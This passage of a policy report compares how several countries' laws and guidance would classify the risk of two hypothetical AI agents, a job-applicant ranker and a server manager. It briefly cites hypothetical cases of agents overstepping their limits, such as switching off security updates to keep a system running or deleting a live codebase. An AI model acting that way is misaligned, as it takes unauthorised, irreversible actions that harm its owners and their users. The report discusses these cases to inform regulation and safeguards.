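In the EU, Agent A is fairly certain to be classified as high-risk, because its intended purpose, evaluating job applicants, is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Ranking applicants is profiling, so the provider cannot use any of the exceptions. The classification is the same even though a recruiter makes the final decision.

The United States has no federal risk level for a private employer's use of Agent A. Colorado's new law will probably cover it from January 2027, because its ranking plays a meaningful role in deciding whom to hire. Whether California's rules apply depends on whether a human reviewer weighs the output against other information. Agent A's recruiter reads only the ranked list and the short reasons, so the rules probably apply until the recruiter starts reading the applications too.

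At a federal agency, Agent A would be high-impact if officials relied on its list, but usually not if they reviewed every application independently.

In Canada, a federal department would have to score Agent A with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment because the agent supports an administrative decision. Its impact level would depend on the department's answers to the assessment. A private employer would not have to score it.

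Singapore does not assign Agent A an official risk level. IMDA gives hiring as an example of where agents may act unfairly, but none of its impact or likelihood factors covers unfairness directly, so an assessor has to consider it under the agent's domain and use. Agent A handles sensitive data but has a small scope of action, and the reversibility factor doesn't apply to it. One employer could reasonably rate it as low-risk and another as high-risk.

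It is unclear how China would classify Agent A. The policy's section on human resources, in Geopolitechs' translation, encourages agents for promoting employment, training workers, settling labour disputes and recovering unpaid wages. It does not mention employers screening applicants. If screening counts as office work, Agent A is in a lower-risk field and its developer mostly assesses its own compliance. A regulator could still decide that the potential impact on applicants is too great for this lighter treatment. Under the separate classification of decisions, choosing whom to interview seems to be reserved for the recruiter, while the agent may rank applicants on its own.

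Taken literally, the five-country security guidance would rule out Agent A, even though the agent can only read. The guidance advises using agents only for non-sensitive tasks, and job applications are full of personal data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend monitoring agents' outputs for signs of bias, so their guidance touches on the main danger to applicants.

### Agent B, the server manager

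It is fairly certain that Agent B is not high-risk in the EU when a retailer uses it, because running a shop's servers is not a listed use. The classification could change if a company sold the same software to manage critical digital infrastructure, where it would depend on whether the software was a safety component.

Colorado's and California's rules don't cover Agent B either, because it makes no significant decisions about people. Canada's directive excludes it for much the same reason.

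American federal agencies are the exception. If one used Agent B to run a system that people rely on for benefits, the agent would be high-impact because its actions could significantly affect access to a critical government service. The system would also need a security level under FIPS 199.

In Singapore, Agent B would appear risky on most of the factors because it has wide permissions, works without a fixed procedure and can permanently destroy records. IMDA gives the deletion of a live codebase as an example of the disruption agents can cause. Agent B's owner could still accept the risk.

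China's classification is again hard to predict. Online retail is not among the fields for which the policy supports mandatory standards, so a small shop's agent probably gets the lighter treatment. The same agent at a platform with hundreds of millions of customers might be treated more strictly, because its potential impact would be much greater. Deleting the only copy of customers' orders would presumably need the owner's authorisation, but the policy does not rule out a standing authorisation for every deletion. Geopolitechs expects regulators to take more interest in ordinary product features, such as whether an agent can delete files or make payments.

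The security guidance is the clearest on Agent B. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. One of their examples closely resembles Agent B's job. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because installing them requires a restart. Agent B's privileges are the deciding criterion, and its irreversible deletions add to the risk.

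### Do the two agents swap places?

Laws about decisions affecting people mostly rank Agent A higher, while guidance about what an agent can do to other systems mostly ranks Agent B higher. Agent A has few permissions, but it doesn't rate low on every technical criterion because it reads sensitive data, which is also why TrustX ARC put it in the top tier.

China might put both agents in the lower-risk group, while an American federal agency might have to call both high-impact. In Singapore, Agent B would probably get the higher rating, but an employer that cared a lot about fair hiring could rate Agent A just as high.

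### South Korea, Japan, Australia and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is similar to the EU's law. It defines "high-impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as energy, healthcare, transport, loan screening and recruitment. Companies that develop AI or build products on it must check whether their system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it is, they must manage its risks, be able to explain its results and have people supervise it. Agent A is in a listed area, but the definition leaves unclear whether the agent's effect is less significant because a recruiter makes the final decision. Agent B is not in a listed area.

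Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which the government has revised to cover agents, are voluntary and set no risk levels. They advise companies to match their safeguards to how severe and how likely a harm is. How both agents are classified would therefore depend on the company, much as in Singapore.

Australia's federal government has an impact assessment for its own civilian uses of AI. Officials rate possible harms by likelihood and consequence, and a use needs a fuller assessment if any harm is rated above low risk. Agent A would probably need one because of the risk of unfair treatment. Agent B might too, because the ratings cover harm in general and aren't limited to administrative decisions as Canada's are.

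The UK has no risk levels for agents. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a joint paper by the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. It is not a statement of policy, but all four agree that existing law applies to agents. To show how much law that can be, DRCF describes a retailer's customer assistant:

- Deciding by itself who gets credit could fall under data protection law.
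- Recommending store credit or insurance could require the retailer to follow financial rules.
- Searching other shops' websites for a product could make it a regulated search service under the Online Safety Act.
- Refusing refunds could break consumer law.

In the UK, Agent A would mainly concern the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. UK law restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people and involve no meaningful human judgement, so it matters, as in California, whether the recruiter exercises such judgement. The regulator also expects an impact assessment when the risk to people is high. Agent B would attract less attention, but accidentally destroying the only copy of its order records could count as a personal data breach, because they contain names and addresses.

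The DRCF also sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. These levels impose no duties. Agent A is roughly an assistant, while Agent B belongs near the top, at levels the regulators considered mostly theoretical in March 2026. Anthropic's usage data show that agents were already deploying fixes to live software by then.

### The approaches side by side

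| Approach | What is classified | Does autonomy count? | Does system access count? | Does reversibility count? | Who classifies | Is it binding? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A system, by intended purpose | Only when the Commission changes the list | No | Only when the Commission changes the list | The provider | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Legal duties for high-risk systems |
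| Singapore's framework | A deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | The organisation using the agent | No | Limits on the agent, human approval and a decision to accept the remaining risk |
| China's Opinions | Decisions by who may take them, and agents by field and impact | Yes, for decisions | Partly, through permissions | Not named | Regulators in sensitive sectors, companies elsewhere | No, though other laws are | Filing, testing and recalls, or self-assessment |
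| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | An agency's use of AI | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | The agency | Yes, for federal agencies | Testing, impact assessment and human oversight |
| Colorado and California | A decision about a person | Yes in California, little in Colorado | No | No | The company | Yes, in Colorado from January 2027 | Notices and rights for the people affected |
| Canada's directive | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | A little | A little | Yes, as part of a total score | The department | Yes, for federal departments | Peer review and, at higher levels, a human decision |
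| Five-country security guidance | A deployment and its single actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | The organisation using the agent | No | Fewer privileges and human approval |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A system, by area of use and effect on people | No | No | No | The company, which can ask the ministry | Yes | Risk management, explanations and supervision |
| Japan's guidelines | Nothing officially | Up to the company | Up to the company | Up to the company | The company | No | Safeguards in proportion to the risk |
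| Australia's government assessment | An agency's use of AI | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | The agency | Yes, for most federal agencies | A fuller assessment unless every risk is low |
| UK regulators' paper | Nothing; it explains existing law | Yes, for significant decisions about people | Mainly access to personal data | No | Companies, subject to up to four regulators | The paper is not, the laws are | Duties under existing law |

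### Why the answers differ

Much of the difference comes from what each government is trying to protect. The EU, South Korea, Canada and Colorado want to protect people from harmful or unfair decisions, so they look first at who is affected. They are much less concerned with an agent that damages only its owner's business. The security agencies look first at what the agent has permission to do, because they want to protect systems and data.

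China wants agents used in most of its economy but also wants to keep control of sensitive sectors, so an agent's sector matters a great deal there. Geopolitechs calls this approach "deploy first, govern along the way". Singapore and Japan also want companies to use agents, but rely on advice. Singapore's IMDA says its framework is meant to help organisations adopt agents with more confidence, and the UK's DRCF likewise says regulation should enable innovation.

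Only Singapore's framework and the five-country guidance explicitly count autonomy, system access and reversibility, and both are voluntary. This is probably because a regulator can prove what a product is for more easily than how autonomous it is. Voluntary guidance can list ten factors without weights because it carries no penalties for weighing them incorrectly.

Rules for a government's own departments fall in between. Canada can ask its officials about reversibility and accept a few debatable answers, but it would be harder to fine a private company over a debatable answer.

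California's definition of human involvement shows that a binding rule for companies can depend on autonomy if the wording is narrow enough. Regulators could perhaps define reversibility just as narrowly, for example by whether a company has shown in a test that it can restore deleted records within a day.

### Using one agent in several countries

Suppose a clothing company buys Agent A and uses it to hire staff in Dublin, Denver, Seoul, Singapore and London. It cannot just follow the strictest country's rules everywhere, because the duties only partly overlap. A vendor that met every EU requirement for high-risk systems would still have to write the notices that Colorado requires. The dates differ too. South Korea's law already applies and Colorado's is due to apply in January 2027, so a company that planned around the EU's December 2027 deadline would be late in both.

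The company's role can also differ by country. In Dublin, the vendor classifies Agent A and has most of the duties, unless the company built the agent itself or changed its purpose. In Singapore, the company does its own assessment. IMDA recommends settling responsibility for security, performance and data protection in the contract with the vendor, and reconsidering the deployment if there are gaps.

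Small changes to the agent can have very different effects across borders. Suppose the company lets Agent A send rejection emails to the applicants at the bottom of its list without asking anyone:

- **EU:** The agent was already high-risk, so its level stays the same.
- **Singapore:** Its scope of action grows, and it now takes irreversible actions.
- **Five-country guidance:** It has more privileges, and an attacker could use it to write to applicants in the company's name.
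- **UK:** The rejections are now decisions without meaningful human involvement, so the restrictions on automated decisions probably apply.
- **South Korea:** It becomes harder to argue that a recruiter's judgement limits the agent's effect on applicants.

Having recruiters read the applications themselves would help in London, and in California if the company hired there, but it would not lower the EU risk level. It would still be useful in Dublin because the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The disadvantage is that recruiters would have more to read, and the company bought Agent A to reduce their reading.

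It therefore makes sense to collect the facts about an agent once and apply each country's test to them. The record would need to include the agent's purpose, the people it affects, its data and permissions, who approves its actions, and how long the company has to undo them. IMDA already recommends giving every agent its own identity, tying it to a responsible person or department, and tracking its permissions centrally. A company with such a register could recheck an agent's classification in South Korea when the agent gains a new permission in Singapore.

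Companies may also need different versions of an agent. Under China's policy, officials are to help Chinese companies comply with foreign rules and adapt their agents to local laws and customs, according to Geopolitechs's translation. But separate versions won't help much if the marketing is the same everywhere. A vendor that tells American customers its general assistant is very good at ranking job applicants will find it hard to convince a European regulator that recruitment is not an intended use.

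Differences between national AI laws matter less for Agent B, because few of those laws give it a risk level. A retailer that serves ten countries from one set of servers has one main technical risk, and the security guidance is useful in all ten. The retailer still has to check each country's data protection and cybersecurity laws.

### Efforts to align the criteria

Countries do not seem to have agreed on how to grade the risk of agents. The closest they have come is the five-country guidance that CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced as the joint work of six agencies. It gives organisations in those countries the same criteria but no common scale.

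Governments also borrow from the same sources. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context. IMDA cites it when separating what an agent can do from how freely it decides. In Hong Kong, the privacy regulator PCPD based its checklist for agents on a guide from mainland China's TC260. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes TC260's guides of this type as practical guidance, not binding regulation. Their non-binding status probably makes them easier to reuse under a different legal system.

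Frameworks that draw on the same source can still classify agents differently. IMDA and DRCF both cite the Knight Institute's levels of autonomy, but IMDA has four degrees of human involvement and DRCF has five levels of AI service. The term "operator" has also changed meaning. The Knight Institute uses it for the user's role at the lowest level, where a person directs the work. DRCF uses it for an agent in the middle of the scale that completes a whole workflow once someone has authorised it. A company that reported an "operator-level" agent to both a British and an American partner could easily cause a misunderstanding.

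People disagree about how closely countries' rules need to match. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes AI companies, warns that conflicting national frameworks could undermine global governance of agents. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes a more relaxed view, that different rules can work together without being identical. Some documents are "anchors" that provide common foundations, and others have "hooks" that connect to them. For example, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, can connect to the EU AI Act's transparency obligations.

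This approach could save companies from describing the same agent in several formats. It would not settle Agent B's risk level, because the EU and the security agencies would still disagree about which facts in the same report matter. That disagreement may be acceptable, since a company can follow both an EU law about hiring and a security guide about permissions. Conflicts would be more serious if one country required an action that another prohibited.

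Agents from different companies that deal with each other are harder to classify, because no single company sees the whole system. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) introduces a memo from a Paris workshop held with Brookings. The foundation thinks current risk frameworks are not equipped for these interactions. If a purchasing agent in Singapore and a sales agent in Germany pushed each other into a bad contract, each could still be classified as low risk in its own country.

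Technical standards are being developed faster than risk levels. Geopolitechs reports that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has started an association to work on how agents connect, identify themselves and get authorisation. Huawei and Lenovo have joined, and the association plans to work with the bodies that write web and internet standards. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes a Chinese project on general security requirements for agents and a testbed for checking their protocols, performance, cooperation and security.

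Common protocols would make some of the criteria easier to check. If agents everywhere declared their identity and permissions in the same format, a regulator in Seoul and a security team in Sydney could verify the same facts about Agent B. Each would still have to decide how much the agent's ability to delete records should count.
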